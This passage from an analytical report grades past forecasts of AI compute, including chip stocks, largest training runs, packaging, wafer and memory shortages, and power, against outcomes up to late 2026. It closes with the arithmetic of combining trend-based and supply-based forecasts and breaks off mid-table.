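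His spending projections were also fairly accurate. He projected that the leading company would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, and Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute. He projected $40 billion for 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend about $50 billion.

Dean's forecast for xAI was much less accurate. The company had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers for 2025, and Dean concluded that it would add 1.3 million H100e to the 200,000 it already had. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was using about 615,000 at the end of the year, a log error of +0.39. Some chips may have been bought but not yet installed, but the announced budget was still a poor guide to what one company would be running by December. The forecast of the world total could still be accurate because the supply chain determined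 that total, regardless of which companies bought the chips.

### The training runs were too large

The forecast had Agent-0 finishing training in May 2025 with 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known training run by then was GPT-4.5's, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the log₁₀ error is +0.4. Agent-1 was due by February 2026 with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known run by then was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the error is +0.9, though it could be smaller if a larger run went unreported. Agent-2 isn't due until March 2027.

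Dean counted operations on 16-bit numbers, and his figure of 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP for Agent-2 uses that count. If developers trained in 8-bit numbers, his runs would contain up to twice as many operations. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, so converting the forecasts to its method would make them look even higher.

This error came from how Dean turned a company's training budget into a model, not from the supply of chips. He had the world's stock of chips within about 10% and OpenAI's share almost exactly right. He also knew roughly how large OpenAI's pre-training runs were, describing a single run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, which is close to the later estimate for GPT-4.5.

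He divided OpenAI's compute for 2024 as follows:

| Use | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% |
| Serving customers | 33% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% |
| Research experiments | 4% |
| Monitoring | 2% |
| Running models to help researchers | 1% |

This puts 65% of the compute into research and development, close to the 70% that spending data suggest for 2024. But Dean gave most of that 65% to training runs and very little to experiments. The 40% he gave to training runs is 62% of the R&D total. Denain and Wu's figure for final runs is 9.6%, so the log error is +0.8.

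His category was broader than theirs, because training runs can include attempts that never lead to a released model, and he counted as training some work that they would call experiments. The 40% would then be a reasonable description of OpenAI's spending but the wrong number for the table of training runs, where all of it goes into one model. Agent-1 would use 40% of the company's chips continuously for seven months, while GPT-4.5 used perhaps 30% for three months.

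Counting only pre-training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Dean expected developers to split training compute about evenly between pre-training and post-training in 2025. That split would put Agent-1's pre-training at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You did not expect a pre-training run half that size before 2027.

He also projected that serving customers would take 30% of the leading company's compute in 2025, but it took about half of OpenAI's, leaving less for training of any kind.

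### Forty million by the end of 2026

Dean's next figure for the world's stock, 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, looks too low. The stock would grow from 20 million to only 40 million if chipmakers sold an average of 5 million H100e a quarter in 2026. They sold about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, so sales would have to almost stop growing.

They don't appear to have done so. Voronoi gives Google's shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 as 976,000 H100e, and its shipments through Broadcom had reached about 2 million by the third quarter of 2026. If total quarterly sales keep growing at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5x a year, chipmakers will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026 and the stock will reach about 53 million. Dean's figure of 40 million would then have a log error of −0.12. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought that the growth in spending pointed to a 2–3x increase in computing capacity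 over the year. That would mean a stock of 40 to 60 million, with Dean's figure at the bottom of the range.

Part of the gap again comes from a difference in definition. His path implies that about 5 million H100e will have been retired by the end of 2026. Adding them back gives 45 million and reduces the error to about −0.07, the same as his error for output in 2025.

The forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 could still prove accurate, even though its figures for earlier dates have been too low. If the stock grows 2.3x a year from 20 million, as Epoch AI expects for installed capacity, it will reach 106 million. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will reach about 135 million.

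### The claim about wafers

Dean thought that wafer production was "very unlikely to bottleneck AI chip production over the next three years." He estimated that TSMC made 2.5 million wafers on its 5- and 3-nanometre processes in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips, and that AI chips used about 3% of those wafers. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. (Four doublings of his 2 million chips actually give 46%, but his own forecast of 25 million chips in 2027 needs only 36%.) He also expected TSMC to expand capacity by about 15% a year. He thought that wafers would begin to limit chip production only after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year.

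The claim was right for 2025. His 9 million H100-sized chips would have taken about 320,000 wafers. Epoch AI later estimated that the four largest designers used about 400,000, so his figure had a log error of −0.10. Even 400,000 wafers was only about an eighth of the world's supply, and packaging and memory limited production, as he had assumed.

The forecast's assumption that wafers would be plentiful failed in 2026, when 3-nanometre wafers became scarce. Dean had added the 5- and 3-nanometre lines together, which could hide a shortage on one of them. He expected Nvidia to move Rubin to the 3-nanometre process, where phone and computer chips already used most of the output. He also cited reports that TSMC's lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity, but that was during the weak phone and computer market of 2023.

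The mistake probably had little effect on his numbers. He forecast output of 25 million H100e in 2026, and chipmakers seem likely to exceed that even though the wafer shortage may be keeping production below demand. The wafer assumption would have mattered more if he had forecast higher output, in line with actual sales.

### The group's own grades and its revised forecast

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Compute growth was "mostly on pace", though the largest training run may have been an exception.

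Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, and AI Futures Project averaged by category so that they would not dominate. Weighting every prediction equally raises the mean pace to 75% and the median to 84%, which suggests that the compute predictions did better than the others. AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had done a larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though it called its uncertainty extremely wide. If that guess is right, the forecast of Agent-1's training compute was about ten times too high, a log error of +1.0.

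Dean's power figures were less accurate than his chip figures. He estimated that the world's AI data centers would need 15 GW at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the chips sold through September of that year have a combined power rating of about 11 GW. Under Epoch AI's rule, data centers draw roughly twice the rating of their chips, so they already needed about 22 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a separate scenario about Europe and AI, estimates capacity at about 30 GW for the start of 2026. Dean's figure is therefore too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2, mainly because he allowed too little power for each chip. He used about 1,000 watts for an H100 in a data center, compared with roughly 1,400 under Epoch AI's rule.

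The AI Futures Project has since lowered its long-range forecast. According to Europe 2031, the 2025 version projected that global AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030, and the group forecasts slower growth in an unpublished update. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gave the updated figure as 300 GW, about 30% lower.

That understates how much the group's view of growth seems to have changed. Going from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 435 GW takes a 29-fold increase, while going from 30 GW to 300 GW takes a tenfold one. If the update starts from roughly 30 GW, average growth over five years falls from about 2x a year to 1.6x. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to a limited supply of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on wafers, and forecasts that growth in AI compute will fall to about 1.25x a year by 2031.

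## Forecasts of a slowdown, 2025 to 2026: lead times, memory and 3 nm wafers

From September 2025, several forecasters argued that the leading developers' compute would soon grow more slowly than it had. They gave three main reasons: larger projects take longer to build, memory and 3-nanometre wafers are in short supply, and the biggest developers will eventually use up the chips they could rent from everyone else. Most of these forecasts put the slowdown in 2028 or later, so it is too early to test their main claims. The parts that can be checked against data up to November 2026 mostly underestimated growth.

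### Longer waits for each tenfold increase

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) uses "lead time" to mean the time between planning an AI model and deploying it. A developer could in theory scale up compute a thousandfold at once, but overestimating the returns would be extremely costly. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to pay for roughly one tenfold increase and see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next.

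Each of these steps takes longer than the one before, because larger amounts of compute require things that take longer to build:

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
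| Upgrade an existing chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase adds about a year. A simple formula shows why that would slow growth. If investors pay for one tenfold step at a time and wait for it to finish, then

> growth per year = 10^(1 ÷ years per step)

Steps of three years allow growth of 2.2x a year, steps of four years 1.8x, and steps of five years 1.6x.

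OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2x, from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, which implies average growth of 1.5x a year.

The five-year delay looks too long. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute, so a trillion-dollar cluster is fewer than two tenfold steps away, and one extra year per step would delay it by less than two years. Even if the delays accumulate, as Epoch AI assumed, and the second step takes two extra years, the total would be under three. Epoch AI was also unsure about the size of the effect, giving the increase as 8 months per step in its caveats and calling 4 months plausible. If the total delay shrinks in proportion, 4 months per step would cut it from five years to less than two.

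The argument also assumes that developers wait to see what one project earns before they start the next, and they don't seem to. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed eight sites in OpenAI's Stargate program. Only the one in Abilene, Texas, had chips running, but OpenAI and its partners had already started the other seven.

The forecast was for a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one to two years if developers gave them a larger share of that total. If total compute spending grew 2.2x a year and the price of compute did not change, that share would have to rise about 2.3x a year. A developer that started at 10% would reach about 50% after two years.

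### OpenAI's own plans as a forecast

Compute forecasts can draw on a company's spending plans as well as past trends and factory capacity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses such plans to estimate how a slowdown would affect the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. In its model, task length grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length.

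They built the compute path in three steps:

1. They estimated what OpenAI spent on research and training from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and converted the dollars into FLOP.
2. They extended the path to 2030 with OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as The Information had reported them in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate.
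3. After 2030 they kept growth at the 2029–2030 rate.

The resulting path stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then flattens. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They call the scenario mainly illustrative, and it assumes that better algorithms come only from more compute for experiments.

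The path covers all research compute, so it gives the size of a training run only if the fraction of that compute used for the run stays constant. Based on the later estimate for GPT-4.5, that fraction fell about eightfold between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Company plans can reveal a slowdown that a trend line cannot, because they reflect contracts and budgets for future years, but they go out of date quickly. TSMC's 2023 packaging plans were too low, and xAI's announced 2025 budget implied about twice as many chips as it was using by December. Whitfill and colleagues used a forecast from 2025, but by May 2026 Epoch AI was citing an internal OpenAI forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5x a year from 1.9 GW.

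For Anthropic's capacity, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have grown rapidly late in the year or used cheaper chips, or the memo may be wrong. Epoch AI therefore gives the estimate a wide range.

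*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post written when Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were the newest large models, arrives at a similar date from the growth of individual clusters. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022, and the post forecast that Abilene would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is about 160 times the computing power in four years, or 3.55x a year. If compute per dollar grows 1.3x to 1.5x a year, spending per cluster has to grow 2.4x to 2.7x a year to sustain that rate. The forecast for Abilene has held up fairly well. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to reach about 1 million H100e by November, equal to roughly 400,000 Blackwell chips.

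### How the shortage moved from packaging to wafers

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on chip output in 2025 because Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of both, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. A high share doesn't by itself prove a shortage, because manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages mostly for AI chips, and AI designers would buy most of the supply even in a glut. The shares are better evidence of how much more the designers could take from other industries. They had almost no packaging or memory left to take, but they could have doubled their use of logic wafers by outbidding phone makers. Other evidence, such as TSMC's unfilled orders, shows that packaging was scarce.

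According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), the main shortage by March 2026 was in logic wafers. Earlier judgements that wafers would not limit output had mostly treated the 5 nm and 3 nm processes together, but the new generation of AI chips in 2026 all needed 3 nm. Nvidia was moving to it with Rubin, Amazon with Trainium3 and Google with its latest TPUs. The processors and network chips in the same servers also use it.

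Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC had been slow to expand, and its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. The company now lacked cleanroom space for more equipment, and SemiAnalysis expected supply to stay below demand for two years.

These shares suggest that the wafer shortage would slow growth most from 2028. Raising AI's share from 60% to 86% gives AI chips 1.4 times as many wafers even if TSMC does not expand, but taking every remaining wafer after that would add only another 16%. Further growth in wafers for AI would therefore depend almost entirely on new factories and on the next process, 2-nanometre, where AI designers will again compete with phone makers.

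Phone makers could free some wafers sooner. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of phone makers' 2026 3-nanometre wafers to AI would yield about 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. At 2.3 H100e each, those TPUs would provide about 3.5 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the year's likely sales. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging.

Packaging had become less of a problem. TSMC was planning its CoWoS capacity around the number of wafers it could supply, and customers could also use other packaging companies or Intel. SemiAnalysis still called CoWoS tight, and TechSoda's estimate of a 20% shortfall early in 2026 suggests the shortage had not ended.

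### Why AI memory uses so much wafer area

Chiam and colleagues named memory as the next constraint after logic. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and they expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. There are three main reasons:

- **Space on the chip.** HBM layers connect through vertical copper channels that pass through the silicon. The channels, and the circuits for HBM's very wide data connection, take up area that ordinary DRAM uses to store bits.
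- **Losses in stacking.** A stack has 8 or 12 layers of memory, and one bad layer or connection can ruin all of them.
- **Speed.** HBM has to meet stricter speed requirements, so more of the finished chips fail testing.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an HBM layer stores half as many bits per square millimetre as ordinary DRAM, passes testing 80% as often, and joins the stack successfully 98% of the time. A stack of eight then yields 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.98⁸, or 34%, of the usable bits the same wafers would yield as ordinary DRAM, so each bit takes 2.9 times the area. HBM4 doubles the number of data connections, and many chips are moving to stacks of 12. If the extra connections lower the density from 50% to 40% of ordinary DRAM's, a stack of 12 yields 25% as many usable bits, and each bit takes 4 times the area.

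Each AI chip is also using more memory. Capacity rises by 50% from Nvidia's Blackwell to Rubin, and Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times Rubin's capacity. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of demand for DRAM bits in 2026. If HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit of other DRAM, it would take about 23% of DRAM wafers. If it needs four times the area, it would take about 28%.

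The ratio also limits how much a fall in phone and computer sales would help. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% drop would free memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But if manufacturers used the freed wafers to make HBM, they would get only a third to a quarter as many bits, enough for 20–27% of that demand.

Manufacturers also had less reason to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. A shortage of ordinary DRAM had pushed its profit margins close to those on HBM or even above them, whereas in 2023 and 2024 HBM's high profits had encouraged conversion. Chiam and colleagues thought AI chip designers would have to pay more in the contracts for 2027 to get extra supply.

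### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A slowdown in chip production would not immediately slow the leading developers, because they use about half or less of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Meta's AI laboratory had 1.00 million. Together with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), they had about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two.

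Epoch AI calls the remainder headroom. The table below shows how fast OpenAI and Anthropic would use it up in Epoch AI's example, where they start with a combined 20% share, and at two other sets of growth rates:

| Years from start | Developers 4x, world 3x | Developers 4x, world 2.5x | Developers 3x, world 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% | 29% |
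| 3 | 47% | 82% | 35% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible | 41% |
| 5 | 84% | impossible | 50% |

With the end of 2025 as the starting point, the developers in Epoch AI's example (the first of the three cases) pass 80% by the end of 2030. If the world's compute grows only 2.5x a year, as sales of new chips have since 2024, they pass 80% in three years. With slower growth in chip production, the developers reach the limit sooner, unless their own growth slows too.

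OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute recently grew faster than in any of these examples. Epoch AI's estimate of it rose 4.9x, from about 0.6 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 2.9 million a year later, while the world's stock of chips grew 2.9x. Their share therefore rose about 1.7x in one year.

The developers probably can't get all of the remaining compute. The five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they use much of it for advertising, recommendations and other customers. Long-term contracts cover some of the rest. A developer can still rent more compute, though. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. That raises Anthropic's share but not the five developers' combined share.

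Serving users may also take much of the new compute that could go to training. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can generate is growing 3–4x a year, while demand for them is growing about 10x. A developer that serves this demand would have less compute for training even as its total compute grew.

Once the developers had most of the world's compute, they could keep increasing their own 4x a year only if world spending on compute tripled annually, even with compute per dollar growing 1.3x a year. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to be about $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Two years of tripling would raise it to about 9%, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

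### What the 2026 data show

| Forecast | Made | Implication for 2026 | Data by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times, Epoch AI | September 2025 | OpenAI's compute spending grows 2.2x or less | Growing about 3x |
| OpenAI's plans, Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | Compute stays near its past trend | Consistent, but the slowdown comes in 2028 |
| Wafer and memory shortage, Chiam and colleagues | March 2026 | Shortages hold chip output below demand | Chip sales still growing about 2.5x |
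| Headroom, Epoch AI | May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic gain share | Very likely for Anthropic, probable for OpenAI |
| Planned data centers, Epoch AI | June 2026 | No site above 1.1 million H100e until October 2027 | About 1.5 million H100e |

The lead-time forecast was too low for the first year. Growth of 2.2x would have taken OpenAI's spending to about $36 billion in 2026, but the company planned to spend $50 billion, a log error of −0.14. The article's main forecast, for the 2030s, could still be right.

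Investors were also less cautious than the argument assumed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing systems and data centers for Anthropic. The company announced the buildout in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and lenders committed much of the money before revenue jumped in early 2026. They release the $34.5 billion for computing systems in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, without waiting to see whether the previous stage made money.

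Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed most of the $34.5 billion those lenders provided. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee paid 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW of computing systems this way through 2028. At the efficiency of Google's current chips, that would be about 20 million H100e, as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The plan depends on suppliers being willing to guarantee much larger sums.

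Revenue also arrived faster than investors could have expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If investors get evidence of returns this quickly, they have less reason to wait between steps.

The cloud companies that own most of the chips could run short of cash sooner. As of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of the five largest was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep expanding after that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their reserves.

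Lists of planned data centers appear to be as unreliable as TSMC's expansion plans. The June list implied that the largest site would grow about 2.2x a year between July 2026 and the start of 2028, compared with 3.3x a year since August 2024. Five months later the largest site had about 1.5 million H100e, slightly above the earlier trend. The list's figure was 27% too low, a log error of −0.13, although part of the gap may come from a revised estimate of the same site.

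The wafer and memory forecast is harder to check because it concerned how many chips the industry would have made without a shortage. Sales growth of 2.5x a year could mean the shortage was mild, or that demand would otherwise have pushed growth much higher. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Those chips use the 3-nanometre process, so Google, at least, could get wafers, perhaps at the expense of other customers.

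Prices are better evidence of a shortage. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, although chips normally become cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive. Higher prices also make it harder to tell how quickly developers are using up the headroom. Spending is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. If each dollar bought 1.3x as much compute as a year earlier, their compute would be growing 3.9x and 5.2x. If they paid the full 30% increase, it would be growing only 2.3x and 3.1x. The world's stock of compute is on course to grow about 2.7x in 2026, so Anthropic's share of it would rise in both cases, but OpenAI's would rise only in the first. The first case is probably closer for OpenAI, which rents most of its chips on long contracts.

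None of these figures measures the size of a training run. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training runs could keep growing 5x a year until some point between September 2026 and September 2027. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, which xAI released two months before the forecast.

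## Comparing the errors and testing a combined forecast

There appears to be no published test that compares the accuracy of trend extrapolation and supply-chain models on training compute. In 2024 Epoch AI projected a trend of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a chip ceiling of 9 × 10²⁹, but both figures are for 2030, so the best evidence comes from forecasts whose dates have passed. The table leaves out alternative fits to the same data, as well as forecasts of packaging and chip sales for 2023, which analysts made within months of the date. CoWoS figures are in thousands of wafers a month, chip figures in millions and training runs in FLOP.

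| Quantity and date | Forecaster | Method | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, end 2024 | Tom's Hardware, 2023 | Industry reports | over 1 | 14.5–16.6 | 35–40 | −0.38 |
| CoWoS, end 2024 | TrendForce, June 2023 | Industry reports | 1.5 | 15.6–16.8 | 35–40 | −0.36 |
| CoWoS, end 2024 | Third party cited by Bajarin, Aug 2023 | Industry reports | 1.4 | 20–25 | 35–40 | −0.22 |
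| CoWoS, end 2024 | JPMorgan, Aug 2023 | Industry reports | 1.4 | 28–30 | 35–40 | −0.11 |
| CoWoS, end 2024 | UDN, Nov 2023 | Industry reports | 1.1 | 35 | 35–40 | −0.03 |
| CoWoS, end 2024 | TrendForce, May 2024 | Industry reports | 0.6 | nearly 40 | 35–40 | +0.03 |
| CoWoS, end 2024 | Epoch AI, Aug 2024 | Industry reports | 0.4 | 33–35 | 35–40 | −0.04 |
| CoWoS, end 2025 | Third party cited by Bajarin, Aug 2023 | Industry reports | 2.4 | 25–30 | 65–75 | −0.41 |
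| CoWoS, end 2025 | Epoch AI, Aug 2024 | TSMC's plan | 1.4 | 54 | 65–75 | −0.11 |
| H100s sold in 2024 | JPMorgan, Aug 2023 | Supply | 1.4 | 4.1–4.2 | 2.7 | +0.19 |
| H100s sold in 2024 | Epoch AI, Aug 2024 | Supply | 0.4 | 1.5–2 | 2.7 | −0.19 |
| H100s sold by end 2024 | Patel and Nishball, Aug 2023 | Supply | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | −0.02 |
| H100e sold in 2025 | Epoch AI, Aug 2024, rebuilt by hand | Supply | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13 | −0.45 |
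| H100e sold in 2025 | Dean, Apr 2025 | Supply | 0.7 | 11 | 13 | −0.07 |
| World stock (H100e), end 2025 | Dean, Apr 2025 | Supply | 0.7 | 18 | 20 | −0.05 |
| Largest run, May 2020 | OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | Trend | 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ | 3.15 × 10²³ | +0.7 to +2.4 |
| Largest run, July 2025 | OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | Trend | 7 | 5 × 10²⁹ to 2.6 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | +3.0 to +4.7 |
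| Largest run, 2025 | Cotra, 2020 | Spending × price | 5 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | −0.1 |
| Largest run, July 2025 | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, all notable models | Trend | 3.4 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | +0.1 |
| Largest run, July 2025 | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, large models | Trend | 3.4 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | −1.35 |
| Largest run, 2025 | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022 | Trend with slowdown | 3 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | −0.8 |
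| Largest run, end 2024 | 2022 tournament | Spending × price | 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | −0.3 |
| Largest run, end 2023 | Patel and Nishball, Aug 2023 | Supply | 0.3 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | +0.3 |
| Largest run, end 2024 | Patel and Nishball, Aug 2023 | Supply | 1.4 | 4 × 10²⁶ (or 2 × 10²⁷) | 5 × 10²⁵ | +0.9 (or +1.6) |
| Largest run, July 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2024 | Trend | 1.2 | 5 to 8 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0 to +0.2 |
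| Largest run, mid-2025 | Epoch AI, Aug 2024 | Trend from Llama 3.1 | 1 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | −0.5 |
| Largest run, May 2025 | Dean, Apr 2025 | Supply | 0.1 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | +0.4 |
| Largest run, Feb 2026 | Dean, Apr 2025 | Supply | 0.8 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | +0.9 |

Forecasts of packaging had a median error of 0.11 (a factor of 1.3), and eight of the nine were too low. The six forecasts of chip numbers did about as well, with a median error of 0.13, some too high and others too low. Only one of the six was for the world's stock of chips, so the low error for that quantity comes from a single forecast, in which the errors in its parts partly cancelled.

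Forecasts of the largest run were much worse, with a median error of 0.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three. Their longer horizons don't explain this, because the six that looked less than 18 months ahead still had a median error of 0.45. The trend forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but all four run forecasts built from chip supply were too high.

The date of scoring can matter as much as the method. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had a log error of −1.3 against Grok 4, but *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* says that the tournament asked about the end of 2024 and that the comparison with Cotra carried the answer over to 2025. At the end of 2024, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the forecasters' error was only −0.3. The known record rose tenfold in the next seven months, so the error of a forecast for "2025" can change by a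 whole log unit depending on the month in which it is scored.

### The arithmetic of combining forecasts

Bates and Granger (1969) took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and merged them, using each one's past errors to set its weight. The merged forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either original. For two forecasts f₁ and f₂, the combination is

> combined forecast = w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₂

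and the weight that makes its error smallest is

> w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two errors and ρ is the correlation between them. The squared size of the combined error is then

> σ² = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

For training compute, f₁ and f₂ should be logarithms, so that forecasts of 10²⁸ and 10²⁶ average to 10²⁷. A plain average would give about 5 × 10²⁷, and the lower forecast would barely affect it.

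Suppose one method typically misses by 0.4 orders of magnitude and the other by 0.6. If their errors are unrelated, the formula gives the better method 69% of the weight and the combined error is 0.33, an improvement of about a sixth. Correlation quickly removes the gain:

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the better method | Combined error, best weights | Combined error, equal weights |
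|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.46 |

If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible combination has an error of 0.39, barely below the 0.40 of the better method alone. Above a correlation of 0.67, the formula gives the worse method a negative weight. A forecaster who doesn't know the error sizes and averages the two forecasts does worse than the better method once the correlation exceeds 0.25.

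Correlated errors matter less when the two forecasts are about equally accurate. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces the airline figures, in which the two original forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188 and their average had 150. These figures imply that the errors had a correlation of about 0.56, but averaging still cut the mean squared error by about a fifth compared with the better forecast.

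*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes, states the theorem that the best-weighted combination of two forecasts never has a larger error variance than the better of the two. The theorem assumes that neither forecast is systematically high or low, and that the forecaster knows the error sizes and their correlation. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the error sizes and correlation from past errors. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of research in *Forecast combinations* and conclude that simple averages are hard to beat. Researchers call this persistent result the "forecast combination puzzle". Simple averages do well partly because there are no weights to estimate badly. For training compute, three or four past cases are far too few to estimate weights, and the supply-based forecasts of runs are biased.

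### Why the two methods tend to miss together

Averaging helps most when one forecast is too high and the other too low. According to Wang and colleagues, this rarely happens because forecasters usually use overlapping information and similar techniques.

Both kinds of compute forecast draw heavily on Epoch AI's data. Dean took his rate of chip improvement from Epoch's historical trend, and the trend line is fitted to compute estimates that are often based on a developer's chip count. Both forecasts would also be wrong in the same direction if investors suddenly spent much more or much less on AI, because factory plans and the size of training runs depend on chip orders.

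The outcome is itself an estimate, so any mistake in it affects both errors. If Epoch AI's figure for the largest run is a factor of two too low, both forecasts look 0.3 too high. Even for Epoch AI's most confident estimates, the uncertainty is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.3. Adding that noise to two unrelated errors of 0.4 and 0.6 gives them an apparent correlation of 0.27, and less certain estimates make it higher. The correlation between measured errors therefore overstates how much the two methods have in common, and nobody can tell by how much without better estimates of the outcomes.

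### Three ways to combine, tested on past cases

The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two forecasts' logarithms. The table shows the results with equal weights for the five cases where a forecaster could have had both a trend and a supply figure. For the largest run, the trend forecast starts from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and grows 4.4x a year, a rate Epoch AI published in 2022. For packaging, it repeats the 2.3x growth that Epoch AI expected for 2024. For the stock, it applies Epoch AI's older figure of 2.3x a year to Dean's starting point.

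| Case | Forecast made | Trend | Supply | Average of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity, end 2025 | Aug 2024 | +0.06 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| World stock, end 2025 | Apr 2025 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
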